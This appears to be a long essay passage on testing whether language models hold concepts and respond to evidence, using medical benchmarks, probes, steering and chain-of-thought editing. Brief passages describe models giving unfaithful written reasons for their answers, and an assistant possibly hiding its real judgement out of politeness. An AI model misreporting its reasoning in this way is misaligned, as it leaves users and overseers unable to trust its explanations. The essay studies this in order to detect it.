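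Most other medical tests measure accuracy. In 2026, Rao and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 written cases, stage by stage. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that announced the results, reports overall scores from 64% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 78% for Grok 4 and GPT-5, with newer models generally ahead. The models did best on final diagnosis and treatment, and worst in the early stages, when they had to list the conditions that could explain the findings so far. Jiang and colleagues describe the typical failure as settling on one diagnosis while the evidence still left several open. A test that marked only the final diagnosis would have missed this failure to respond properly to evidence.

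Accuracy tests can also make a model look better than it is. In 2026, Brodeur and colleagues compared a model with several hundred physicians in five experiments. Jiang and colleagues report that the model matched or exceeded the physicians on triage and on reasoning under uncertainty. *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026) identifies the model as o1-preview. The same model scored 58.2% on McCoy's questions.

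Part of the difference may come from the marking. The most quoted result from Brodeur's study is a score of 89% against 34%. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the blogger allenlimd points out that the marking scheme behind this result gave points for up to 22 items and deducted none for unnecessary or wrong tests. An assistant that ordered every test for every patient would do very well under such a scheme, even though its answers wouldn't depend on the patient. The criticism applies to only one of the study's five experiments.

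### Definitions and coherence

Mancoridis and colleagues also measured accuracy. They found that models defined concepts well but often misapplied them, which they call "Potemkin understanding". A model with Potemkin understanding correctly answers questions that would show understanding in a person, but then makes mistakes that no person would make. Each task had a correct answer, and the models received no new evidence while working on it.

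A small change would make this a test of how a model responds to evidence. Suppose a model defines a haiku correctly, then writes a poem with eight syllables in the middle line and calls it a haiku. The examiner gives the model the syllable count and asks whether the poem is a haiku. If the model withdraws its claim and fixes the line, it treats the count as relevant to whether something is a haiku, and its first attempt looks more like poor counting. If it accepts the count and the definition but still calls the poem a haiku, it is much less plausible that it means haiku by "haiku".

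Tests of *probabilistic coherence* check whether a model's probabilities fit together. The simplest asks how likely it is that a wound is infected and how likely it is that it isn't, and checks that the two answers add up to 1. Another compares the model's confidence before a finding with what its confidence would be afterwards. If *I* is infection and *E* is pus, a coherent thinker's probabilities satisfy

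$$P(I) = P(I \mid E)\,P(E) + P(I \mid \neg E)\,P(\neg E)$$

The vertical bar means "given", and ¬*E* means that there is no pus. Suppose the assistant gives a cut a 0.20 chance of being infected and a 0.20 chance of producing pus, and puts the chance of infection at 0.60 with pus and 0.10 without. The right-hand side is then 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20, which matches the first answer, so the four answers are consistent. If the assistant had put the chance of infection without pus at 0.20, the right-hand side would be 0.28. Its answers would then treat pus as evidence of infection without treating the absence of pus as evidence against it, which is a mistake no matter how common infection is.

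An advantage of this test is that it doesn't require anyone to know the right probabilities, but this also limits what a pass can show. An assistant could treat large feet as strong evidence of infection and still pass, provided it treated small feet as evidence against infection. It would also pass if its word "infected" referred to the locker keys of infected patients, since consistency alone can't determine what a word refers to.

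### Asking for numbers or watching choices

The examiner also has to decide what kind of answer to ask for. Stated probabilities are precise enough to show that an assistant changed its estimate in the right direction but only half as far as it should have. But they also test its skill with numbers, which is separate from its ability to recognise infections. An assistant might respond sensibly to evidence but always say "80%" where it would otherwise say "probably".

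Choices avoid this, but they can hide a change in confidence. Suppose missing an infection is nineteen times as bad as an unnecessary visit to the doctor. The assistant should then recommend a visit whenever the chance of infection is above 0.05. If it learns that an allergy explains the redness, and its confidence in an infection falls from 0.43 to 0.20, it should still recommend a visit. To see the change, the examiner needs to offer choices with different thresholds, such as whether to start antibiotics before the laboratory result arrives.

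She could also run the same prompt a hundred times and count how often the assistant says "infected". But a count of 70 doesn't mean the assistant's confidence is 0.7. A doctor who thinks each of a hundred identical wounds is 70% likely to be infected will say "probably infected" about all of them.

Asking for a judgement before and after presenting the finding in one conversation is closest to normal use. But the first answer stays in the context window, and the assistant may repeat it to stay consistent or change it because being asked again suggests it was wrong. Asking with and without the finding in separate conversations avoids this, but then the assistant never has to revise a judgement. If the two methods give different results, the earlier answer is probably influencing the later one.

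She also needs several wordings of each case, and a doctor should check that they all contain the same evidence. For example, "the skin is a bit pink" doesn't give the same evidence as "the skin is red and hot". Ten wordings of one case still count as one case, because they all depend on the same piece of medical knowledge.

A change of wording can also bring in background information. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026) compared three GPT and three Claude models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. When cases were put in formal terms, Claude Opus 4.8 found the intended answer every time and GPT-5.5 did so 73% of the time. But putting the problems in a scientific setting affected the Claude models more than the GPT models. Some of that effect may be reasonable, since words from biology give a reader other facts to consider. The differences also describe only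 the six selected models and may not hold for others from the same companies.

### How new does a case have to be?

A model's good answers are weak evidence that it has the concept being tested if it saw the questions in training. Testers can write new questions, but Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Deflating Deflationism* that how new these must be is a murky theoretical question. They note that changing only the characters' names in a familiar question might leave it just as easy to answer from memory.

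In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and his injured son is taken to hospital, where the surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In 2024, language models often gave this answer even when the riddle had been changed so that the mother died in the crash. The changed riddle uses nearly all the same words as the original, but the familiar answer is now impossible. The examiner could change a textbook question about infection in the same way, altering only the fact on which the answer depends.

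*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* applies this idea to multiple-choice questions. The researchers took 100 questions from a standard medical set and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the changed questions and 68 were usable. Six models then answered both versions. If a model had only learned which option goes with which question, it would choose one of the wrong options in the new version. The test still measures accuracy, though, and a lower score on the new version could have another cause. To choose "None of the other answers", a model has to rule out every alternative, while in the original version it only has to recognise a good answer.

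To guarantee that the model had never seen the case, the examiner could invent a disease called "blue shin", list its signs and ask about patients who might have it. But this would test whether the model can learn a new concept from a description, and a model might do that well while still using "infected" to mean "looks inflamed".

Grzankowski and colleagues add that people depend on previous exposure and on how a question is put. A surgeon recognises an infected wound partly because she has seen hundreds of them. It would be unfair to require a model to answer without drawing on anything it has read. For the evidence standard, it is most important that the combination of finding and background is new. A model may have read thousands of laboratory reports about infected wounds, but few from a laboratory that printed every result the wrong way round.

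### When the doctors disagree

Script concordance tests let the panel decide what the reasonable response is, and their supporters see it as a strength that a student can get credit for a minority view. But if five doctors answer +1 and five answer −1, either answer earns full marks and 0 earns nothing, even though a student who knew that experts were evenly split on the finding might reasonably have answered 0.

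The doctors may also disagree because they have different background information. One might work where a new antiseptic cream gives half her patients red skin, while another has never heard of it. They could still agree about what redness shows when the cream is in use and when it isn't. The examiner can check this by telling all the doctors about the cream and asking again. If they now agree, the original question left out something that the assistant needed too.

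When the doctors still disagree, she can accept any answer within their range, or use that case only to compare models. She can also rely more on cases where the answer follows from the facts she has given. For example, doctors who disagree about how much weight to put on redness should still agree that a laboratory's result is worthless if the samples were mixed up.

Panels are also expensive. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners*, a study of script concordance tests written by AI, explains that ordinary script concordance tests need several specialists to answer many questions carefully and consistently. A language model could replace the panel at much lower cost, but the test would then measure how far one model agrees with another. If both models overreacted to irrelevant facts in the same way, the model being tested would get full marks.

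Clinicians also have to decide how much each mistake matters. Ismail and colleagues wrote five difficult clinical scenarios with 184 marking criteria, weighted by importance. According to Jiang and colleagues, the models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those essential to safety, a gap that a plain average would have hidden.

### Does brittleness show that the concept is missing?

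Critics of language models often argue from failures like these. Grzankowski and colleagues call the argument the *robustness strategy* and illustrate it with a student who does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. Her tutor begins to suspect that she has memorised the answers. Likewise, if a model has an ability, it should succeed at every kind of task for which that ability is enough. When it fails at one, we should become less confident that the ability explains its successes.

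Grzankowski and colleagues accept that such failures can be informative, but they urge caution for several reasons, including the difference between competence and performance. Older models often miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry" because the software had already split the word into pieces such as "str", "aw" and "berry". The mistake reflects how the models received the word more than their ability to count. Similarly, an assistant might misread a badly formatted table of laboratory results and give the wrong advice, even though it understands what a positive result would mean.

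People also make predictable mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two" without noticing that Moses should be Noah, even though they know who Noah was. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that the changed surgeon riddle misleads a model in a similar way, by triggering a familiar answer too quickly. They present this as a suggestive comparison and don't claim to know that the causes are the same.

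They also raise what they call the *specificity problem*. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts something they believe. We could define belief so strictly that a system without this discomfort has no beliefs, or so loosely that a chess computer has some. Before treating a difference between a model and a person as a failure, we have to decide whether it concerns the ability itself or only the human way of having it.

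The evidence standard helps with that decision because it requires a reasonable response to evidence. An assistant can have the concept of infection without being slow, anxious or good at counting letters, but it fails the standard if irrelevant facts regularly change its diagnosis. In that case, pointing out that people are biased too is only a partial defence. People who miss the mistake about Moses usually see it once somebody points it out, and an assistant with the concept of infection should likewise change its answer once somebody explains why the peanut allergy has nothing to do with the redness.

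How much a failure counts also depends on how hard the case was. The table gives invented probabilities of passing three tests for an assistant whose word means "infected" and one whose word means "looks inflamed".

| Test | "Infected" passes | "Looks inflamed" passes | A pass favours "infected" by | A failure favours "looks inflamed" by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pus and spreading redness | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.1 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
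| An allergy explains the redness | 0.90 | 0.15 | 6 to 1 | 8.5 to 1 |
| Several findings with a long chain of corrections | 0.30 | 0.01 | 30 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |

Passing the hardest test would be excellent evidence that the assistant means infected, but failing it would be almost no evidence that it doesn't, since most assistants with the concept would fail too. So critics who collect failures on very hard or confusing cases have less evidence than it may seem. People who defend a model by pointing to its success with ordinary wounds have even less. Repeated failures on the allergy test would be much harder to explain away, especially if the assistant passed similar tests on other subjects.

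### Mistakes that have no reason

Interpretationism can lead us to attribute sensible beliefs to an AI system even when its answers don't reflect any. Suppose the assistant says "infected" when the options appear in one order and "not infected" when they appear in another. It may simply tend to choose the first option, for no reason, but we could also interpret it as taking the order as a hint from the examiner. Browning and Theunissen recommend a pragmatic approach, in which researchers can explain different pieces of behaviour in different ways.

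An explanation of this kind should predict other mistakes, since otherwise it could be used to excuse any mistake. A tendency to choose the first option, for example, should also affect answers about capital cities and car engines. The examiner can therefore make the same changes of order and wording in tests on other subjects. If the assistant changes its answers equally often on every subject, its mistakes about infection are no special evidence against its concept of infection, although they still make it a worse source of advice. If only its answers about infection are unstable, the instability probably has something to do with how it understands infection.

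One difficulty is that we know much more about human slips than about a machine's. We expect a tired nurse to misread a label, but not to forget what infection is because somebody has mentioned plant cells. The abstract of the talk *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system. It proposes that these patterns may reveal something about human thinking that is essential to what we mean by "concept" but that earlier research mostly overlooked.

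If that is right, the evidence standard may leave something out. For example, someone who can diagnose an infected shin can nearly always tell whether an infected finger is the same sort of problem, so nobody thinks to check. But a strange pattern of mistakes doesn't by itself show that a model lacks a concept. An octopus would probably make strange mistakes too, and Robert Williams counts octopuses among possible thinkers. The examiner needs to know whether the mistakes fit a rival concept or are so scattered that no interpretation predicts them.

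### Testing the assistant where it works

Friedman and Duede think researchers should study language models more the way biologists study animals. Their proposal, *ecologically sensitive behavioural analysis*, is to observe what a whole system does across the varied conditions in which people use it.

They model their argument on one from neuroscience, which they illustrate with weakly electric fish. These fish use an electric field to find their way in the dark, and when two meet, they adjust their fields to avoid interfering with each other. Researchers first mapped this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. After watching the fish hunt, they realised that signals like these were mainly for communication and that prey produced much narrower ones. When they tried narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed. A researcher who gives a language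 model only exam questions might miss abilities or faults in the same way.

Friedman and Duede treat a language model's environment as the conversation, broadly understood. They list four things researchers can vary: the model's weights and standing instructions, the user's prompts, the tools available to the model, and what its context window retains from earlier. They count both the model's words and its actions, including which tools it uses, as behaviour.

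This would change the examiner's tests considerably. A script concordance test presents one finding at a time, with the cue that it may matter. In a clinic, the assistant might have to pick out the important fact from forty messages, and it gets some of the evidence only by asking. So the examiner could put a notice about a faulty batch of swabs in the clinic's files and see whether the assistant looks for it when a result contradicts all its other evidence. She could mention the user's allergy on Monday and the redness on Thursday to see whether the assistant connects them. She could also compare what the assistant says about the wound with whether it books an appointment. If it tells the user she is probably fine but marks her case as urgent, it may be hiding its real judgement out of politeness.

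Friedman and Duede give the example of Geng and colleagues (2025), who compared models' words with their actions. They first asked models for their views on moral and political questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and gave them related choices, such as whether to pick disposable or reusable cutlery. The models then debated the question, heard attempts to persuade them, or read about the subject. Afterwards, both their stated views and their choices had shifted significantly.

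That result shows that what models say and what they do can change together, which a quiz couldn't have shown. But it doesn't show whether the models were responding to evidence, because a gullible reader and a reasonable one will both change their minds after reading. To tell them apart, the researchers would have to give some models good arguments and others bad ones of the same length and tone. Changes of mind would count in favour of a model only if they depended on the quality of the arguments.

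Friedman and Duede also call for *severe tests*, an idea from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A system passes a severe test of a hypothesis only if the hypothesis is true, or very nearly so. The hardest test in the table is severe in this sense, because an assistant that meant "looks inflamed" would pass it only 1% of the time. But Friedman and Duede later describe a severe test as one in which a system that doesn't show an ability almost certainly lacks it. The hardest test doesn't meet this different requirement, because an assistant with the concept fails it 70% of the time. To draw both conclusions, an examiner needs tests that an assistant with the concept will nearly always pass and one without it will nearly always fail.

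Friedman and Duede think researchers can answer many questions about trust and safety while largely setting aside whether models have mental states. Discovering concepts is not the main purpose of their proposal. They also accept that good behaviour in one context may not carry over to another, and they see this caution as a virtue. Their advice is enough for a hospital that wants to know only whether its assistant handles its patients' messages safely.

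Someone who says that the assistant has the concept of infection is committed to predictions about untested cases, such as an infected tooth, a cat's ear or a wound in a novel, because a concept is a reusable component of thought. No set of tests can cover every case, but she can choose ones that differ as much as possible from those the assistant has already handled well, since another shin wound would add little. If the assistant also handles the tooth, the cat and the novel sensibly, the concept of infection explains all its answers, while anyone who denies that it has the concept must find a separate explanation for each success or a rival concept that covers them all.

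## Looking for sensitivity to evidence inside the model

Each of a machine's successes could have a separate explanation. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose programmers have stored every sensible conversation of a certain length. When someone types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts the same way and prints the next line. A version for wounds would answer "infected" when told of pus and redness, withdraw the diagnosis when told about the allergy, and correctly interpret results from the laboratory that printed them the wrong way round. It would pass all the examiner's tests, yet most people feel that it has no concept of infection.

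How an interpretationist replies depends on which facts the interpreter may use. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers contrasts Davidson's interpreter, who knows only the subject's behaviour, with Lewis's, who knows all the physical facts about the subject. Davidson's interpreter would have to credit the machine with the concept, but he could reply that nobody could build it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10<sup>470</sup> possible messages of 100 tokens, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sap> atoms. Few of those messages make sense, but even those are far too many to store. Our intuitions about such an impossible object may therefore be poor evidence.

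Lewis's interpreter could open the machine and find that its line about an infected shin and its line about an infected tooth have nothing in common. The programmers wrote each line separately, and the machine's replies are reasonable only because the programmers were reasonable. If a concept is a reusable component of thought, the machine has no concepts, since it never reuses anything.

The medical assistant can't be Block's machine, but it might rely on memorised text more than its answers suggest. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that memorisation and a partly random kind of table look-up can't explain everything language models do, and that internal representations are the only plausible alternative. He leaves open whether these represent the world or only features of text.

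Researchers can sometimes watch a network switch from memorising answers to calculating them. Beckmann and Queloz describe a small network that Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 to add numbers on a loop of 113, the way hours add on a clock. On this loop, 55 + 71 is 13. The network soon got every sum in its training set right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, it got nearly all the new ones right too. Nanda and colleagues found that it now turned each number into an angle and added the angles. Its score on the training sums was the same as when it had only memorised them.

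Herrmann and Levinstein have a practical reason for looking inside the model. We can find out whether a person thinks rain is more likely than snow by letting her choose between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. A model has no use for the dollar, but researchers who have its weights can read and edit every number inside it and restart it from the same state as often as they like.

### Probes and what they show

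To look for an internal state that goes with infection, the examiner could train a probe. She collects a few thousand messages, labels each "infected" or "not infected", and runs them through the model. At one layer, she copies the list of activations for the last token, **x**. The probe is a separate, small classifier that receives only this list and never the message. A linear probe calculates

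$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b$$

and outputs "infected" if the result is positive. Training adjusts the weights **w** and the number *b* until the outputs match her labels as often as possible. Geometrically, **w** is a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far each message lies along it. If the probe also does well on new messages, that layer carries information about her labels.

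This is the tracking standard again, and it has the same problem of deciding what the state tracks. Beckmann and Queloz point out that a probe trained to detect politicians may have learned to detect politics, or people, if the examples without politicians were badly chosen. The examiner's probe may likewise have learned "has pus". Herrmann and Levinstein found this kind of failure in probes that other researchers had trained to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true. The probes were more than 80% accurate on a set of common facts, none of which contained a "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some further training on negated sentences.

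A probe can also detect something that the model ignores. To check for this, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. Kenneth Li, who led the original Othello-GPT study, explained the idea with a story that Beckmann and Queloz retell. Two friends play Othello by an open window, calling out their moves. A crow that can hear them but can't see the board starts calling out legal moves too. On its perch, the friends find two sorts of seed arranged like the pieces on the board. They rearrange the seeds, and the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement, which shows that it was using the seeds.

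Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg ran the equivalent experiment on Othello-GPT in 2023. Earlier linear probes had failed because they looked for the wrong concept, black and white discs, so the new probes looked for "mine" and "yours", which swap with every turn. These probes read nearly every square correctly, and editing the activations along their directions changed the model's moves to match, as in the original study. But a list of Othello moves is never misleading evidence about the board, so this experiment can't distinguish a state that responds to evidence from one that simply tracks the facts.

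An accurate probe can also be a poor guide to where to intervene. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark trained two kinds of probe on true and false statements about cities, then pushed a model's activations along each probe's direction to make it treat false statements as true. On their scale, 0 means the push had no effect and 1 means the model treated the false statements just like true ones. In the smaller of their two Llama models, one direction scored 0.13 and the other 0.77.

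Chalmers describes the difference as one between *information* and *use*. The information a state carries depends on what causes it, and its use is what it causes. A method can reveal one without the other. In 2022 Meng and colleagues edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, which changed some uses of the supposed belief but not others. The edited model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but when prompted with "Rome has a tower called", it did not complete the sentence with the Eiffel Tower.

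The evidence standard needs both halves, but the first changes. The state should rise when the user gives good evidence of infection, even if a laboratory error has made that evidence misleading.

### Conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal state should meet, at least roughly, before we treat it as a belief. *Accuracy* requires the state to mark mostly true sentences as true, on subjects where we would expect the model to be right. *Coherence* requires it to mark sentences consistently, so that "the cup is right of the dog" and "the dog is left of the cup" get the same answer, and to cover combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". *Uniformity* requires the same method of reading the state to work on all subjects, including cities and numbers. *Use* requires the model to rely on the state in producing its output. For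 example, if a researcher shifts the state towards marking "umbrellas keep people dry" as false, the model might advise someone going out in the rain to take a newspaper instead.

None of these conditions requires a state to respond to evidence. Accuracy is a form of tracking, and use concerns only the state's effects. Uniformity comes closest to requiring a reusable component, though Herrmann and Levinstein include it mainly because researchers couldn't work with a state they had to find again for every subject. A state could meet all four conditions by marking "infections cause fever" as true and guiding the assistant's advice accordingly, yet never change in response to anything a user wrote about her shin. Herrmann and Levinstein left how beliefs should change over time for later, partly because the methods for measuring it were immature.

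### Concepts in pictures

*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) is one of the more careful attempts to turn a philosophical theory of concepts into experiments. Its criteria come from a 1998 book by Jerry Fodor, who held that concepts apply to things in the world, combine into larger concepts and cause behaviour. Lovering and Pavlick tested five image networks, three of them already trained on large collections of pictures. Each network had to sort pictures into 18 invented classes with names like "dax" and "blick". Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes, and a clean or fuzzy outline. A dax, for instance, was a horizontal row of ovals with clean outlines.

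The networks did well on three of the four tests:

- *Grounding*. They named about 98% of the pictures correctly. When the researchers gave 99% of the training pictures in each class the same colour, the three experienced networks still got about 75% right on pictures where colour was no guide. Guessing would give 5.6%.
- *Reuse*. A probe that had learned "vertical" from one combination of shape and outline could usually find it in others.
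- *Separability*. Removing the information about layout from a network's activations mostly left the information about shape and outline intact.

All five failed the fourth test, on causality. With the layout information removed, a network should no longer have been able to tell apart two classes that differ only in layout, but it still could, far more often than chance. Apparently the network's labels did not depend on the part of the activations that the probe read.

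Lovering and Pavlick don't conclude that the networks lacked the concepts. Their method removed only the clearest direction for layout, and removing more directions damaged everything else. A network might also have one state for "horizontal" and another for the whole combination, and use only the second to name the picture. These were small vision networks by current standards, and better editing tools might give a different result. The grounding test was also a test of tracking. It included a misleading cue, colour, but nothing to indicate that a network should stop relying on it.

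### Features that respond to mentions

Beckmann and Queloz make a more positive case for language models. They define *conceptual understanding* as the ability to connect the different ways something can appear. A model has it when it forms a *feature*, a direction in its activations that all those appearances share. Training produces such features because they help with prediction. A model that represents "San Francisco's most famous landmark" and "the orange bridge in SF" as the same thing will predict the next word better in both cases.

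The Golden Gate Bridge pattern is their main example. Researchers found it with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few items from a long list, which had up to 34 million items for Claude 3 Sonnet. Another item responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes, which suggests something like "transport infrastructure". Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge a debate about how often these items are the model's own features, since some fail on new data or are statistical artefacts. Chalmers adds that just under half of the items seemed to have a clear meaning, and that Claude itself interpreted them.

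The bridge feature poses a further problem for the evidence standard because it responds to mentions of the bridge, and a mention isn't evidence that the bridge is there. A feature that responded to "infected", "septic" and the German *infiziert* would unify several ways of talking about infection, but it would probably be just as active for "this wound is not infected". Chalmers points out that finding the concepts *kill* and *humans* active in a system doesn't reveal whether it is representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The examiner needs to find a state that accompanies the judgment that the wound is infected, and the evidence for that judgment may never mention infection.

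### A direct test

Suppose she finds a candidate for such a state. She can check it most easily on a scale of log odds, where independent pieces of evidence add up. With the invented figures for the cut shin, the state should start at −1.39. Redness adds 1.10 and pus adds 1.79, which brings it to 1.50, or a probability of 0.82. When the user mentions the allergy that explains the redness, the state should drop by 1.10 and keep the contribution from the pus. It should move in the right direction each time, and by roughly the right proportion, but it needn't match these numbers.

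A researcher should find the model's internal state for infection using one kind of evidence and test it with others. If she trains a probe on descriptions of pus and redness, the probe should also respond to reports of a scan or a tissue sample that don't use the word "infected". It should not respond to a peanut allergy. A reversed laboratory result should move the probe's reading in the opposite direction from what the printed words suggest.

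Then she has to find out how the state affects the assistant's answers. She could push it up while the user reports that the skin looks normal. If the state means "infected", the assistant should start to suggest a deep infection, recommend a scan and predict that a blood test will show inflammation. If it means "looks inflamed", the assistant is more likely to contradict the user's description of the skin. A push of the same size in a random direction should have neither effect. She could also hold the state at its starting value and then mention pus. If the assistant's diagnosis changes anyway, the evidence is reaching the diagnosis by another route, as the layout information seems to have done in Lovering and Pavlick's networks.

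Passing all this would be much better evidence than good answers alone, but failing would be harder to interpret, because the evidence standard doesn't require a single state. An assistant might combine findings in several places at once and still respond to them sensibly. Beckmann and Queloz think such parallel mechanisms are one reason a model's understanding differs so much from ours.

### The closest experiments

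Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, ran an experiment with much of this design. They gave models of 7 and 13 billion parameters a premise, such as that a picture shows four children playing in water, followed by a hypothesis, such as that the children are wet. A probe estimated how likely the model took the hypothesis to be. The researchers then said that the premise was incorrect, swapped it for an unrelated one, replaced it with random characters or left it out.

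They measured each error as a fraction of the real premise's effect. If the real premise raises the probe's reading from 0.5 to 0.8 and an unrelated premise raises it to 0.65, the error is one half. The probes generally responded to the premises, but they often responded to irrelevant text too, and the kind of error varied with the layer, the model and the type of sentence. When the researchers moved the premise's representation along the probe's direction, the reading for the hypothesis also shifted. They concluded that the model's inference depends partly on that direction.

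Saying that a premise is incorrect is different from undercutting it, though. To undercut it, the researchers could have told the models that the person describing the picture had been looking at the wrong one, but they didn't. It is also unclear whether a model should accept the text's claim that a premise is incorrect or stick to what it learned in training. Schouten and colleagues scored the two policies separately because no model could follow both perfectly.

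More recent work describes such states in probabilistic terms. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats both text and interventions as changes to a model's log odds. Text supplies evidence, while *steering*, which adds a fixed direction to the activations, shifts the log odds by the same amount whatever the text. Steering the assistant towards "infected" would then be like telling it that half of all cuts are infected instead of a fifth. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studies how models represent probability distributions inferred from a prompt. These representations lie along curves in activation space, so steering in a straight line can change more than the researcher intended.

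*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) tested whether a model uses such states. It averaged the model's activations over 500 examples in which the model should have held a particular belief strongly, then inserted the average into other cases. The model's recommendation changed to fit the inserted belief, while a random insertion barely affected it.

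The same answer can rest on very different amounts of evidence, a complication that Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) study in *Same Answer, Different Future*. Someone who has seen one head in two coin tosses and someone who has seen twenty in forty should both expect heads half the time. But if the next toss is heads, the first person's estimate should rise to 0.60 and the second's only to about 0.51. Li and colleagues tested nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, measuring how many new tosses would carry as much weight as each belief. For a belief based on 64 tosses, the number should be 64. It was between 20 and 53 when the models had read the full list of tosses, and between 9 and 151 when they had read only the totals. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

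Li and colleagues also used steering to give models the estimate that a long list of tosses would have produced. In the two models with 8 billion parameters, sixteen new tosses undid this estimate, but an unrelated passage of the same length did not. The estimate persisted in another model with a different design. The researchers suggest that models mostly hold an answer without the evidence behind it, and recover the evidence by rereading the text.

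If that is right, the examiner could find a state that rises when the text mentions pus, falls when it mentions the allergy and drives the assistant's advice, but doesn't record how well supported the diagnosis is. This needn't count against crediting the assistant with the concept of infection, since a doctor who rereads the notes before changing her mind still has that concept. But inserting "infected" into the activations would not be the same as giving the assistant evidence, because the text would contain no evidence for it to reread.

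Li and colleagues also give models only one kind of evidence about a coin, its tosses, and never tell them that the tosses were misreported. Nobody seems to have run an experiment on an ordinary concept like infection that combines several unrelated kinds of evidence, defeaters for each, and interventions on whatever state they share.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Reading the assistant's reasoning might be an easier way to find out what influenced its judgement. Chalmers hopes that researchers will one day build a *thought log*, a running record of what a system judges, wants and supposes. An extended version, which he calls *reason logging*, would also link each judgement to the earlier ones that led to it. An entry might read "wound probably infected, 0.82, because of pus and spreading redness". That is almost exactly the information we would need to apply the evidence standard. Models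 that reason in writing before they answer already produce something that looks like such a log.

A model's written reasons for an answer may not be the real ones. Chalmers cites 2023 experiments by Turpin and colleagues which suggest that models often misstate why they gave an answer. These experiments are weak evidence about today's systems because they came before OpenAI's o1, the 2024 model that made a long chain of reasoning part of every answer. Chalmers adds that even honest reasoning is likely to leave a great deal out.

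In Li and colleagues' coin experiment, the models' written reasoning affected their answers. When the models first wrote down how many heads and tails they had seen, a belief based on 64 tosses carried as much weight as 58 to 67 new ones, whether they had read the list of tosses or the totals. When the written count was wrong, the answer followed it. But some larger models could estimate the share of heads from the list without writing anything, even though they rarely counted correctly when asked to. If one of them explained such an estimate by citing a count, the explanation would probably be false.

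The examiner can check the assistant's reasoning in the same way, by editing it. Suppose the assistant writes "the redness is spreading, so this is probably infected". She changes the line to say that the allergy explains the redness, and lets the assistant continue. If the diagnosis doesn't change, it didn't depend on that line. If it does change, the line mattered, but she still doesn't know why the assistant wrote it. The assistant may have settled on infection because a neighbour said so, and then cited the redness to justify it. To find out, she has to remove the neighbour's opinion from the user's message, keep the redness, and see whether the assistant still writes the same line.
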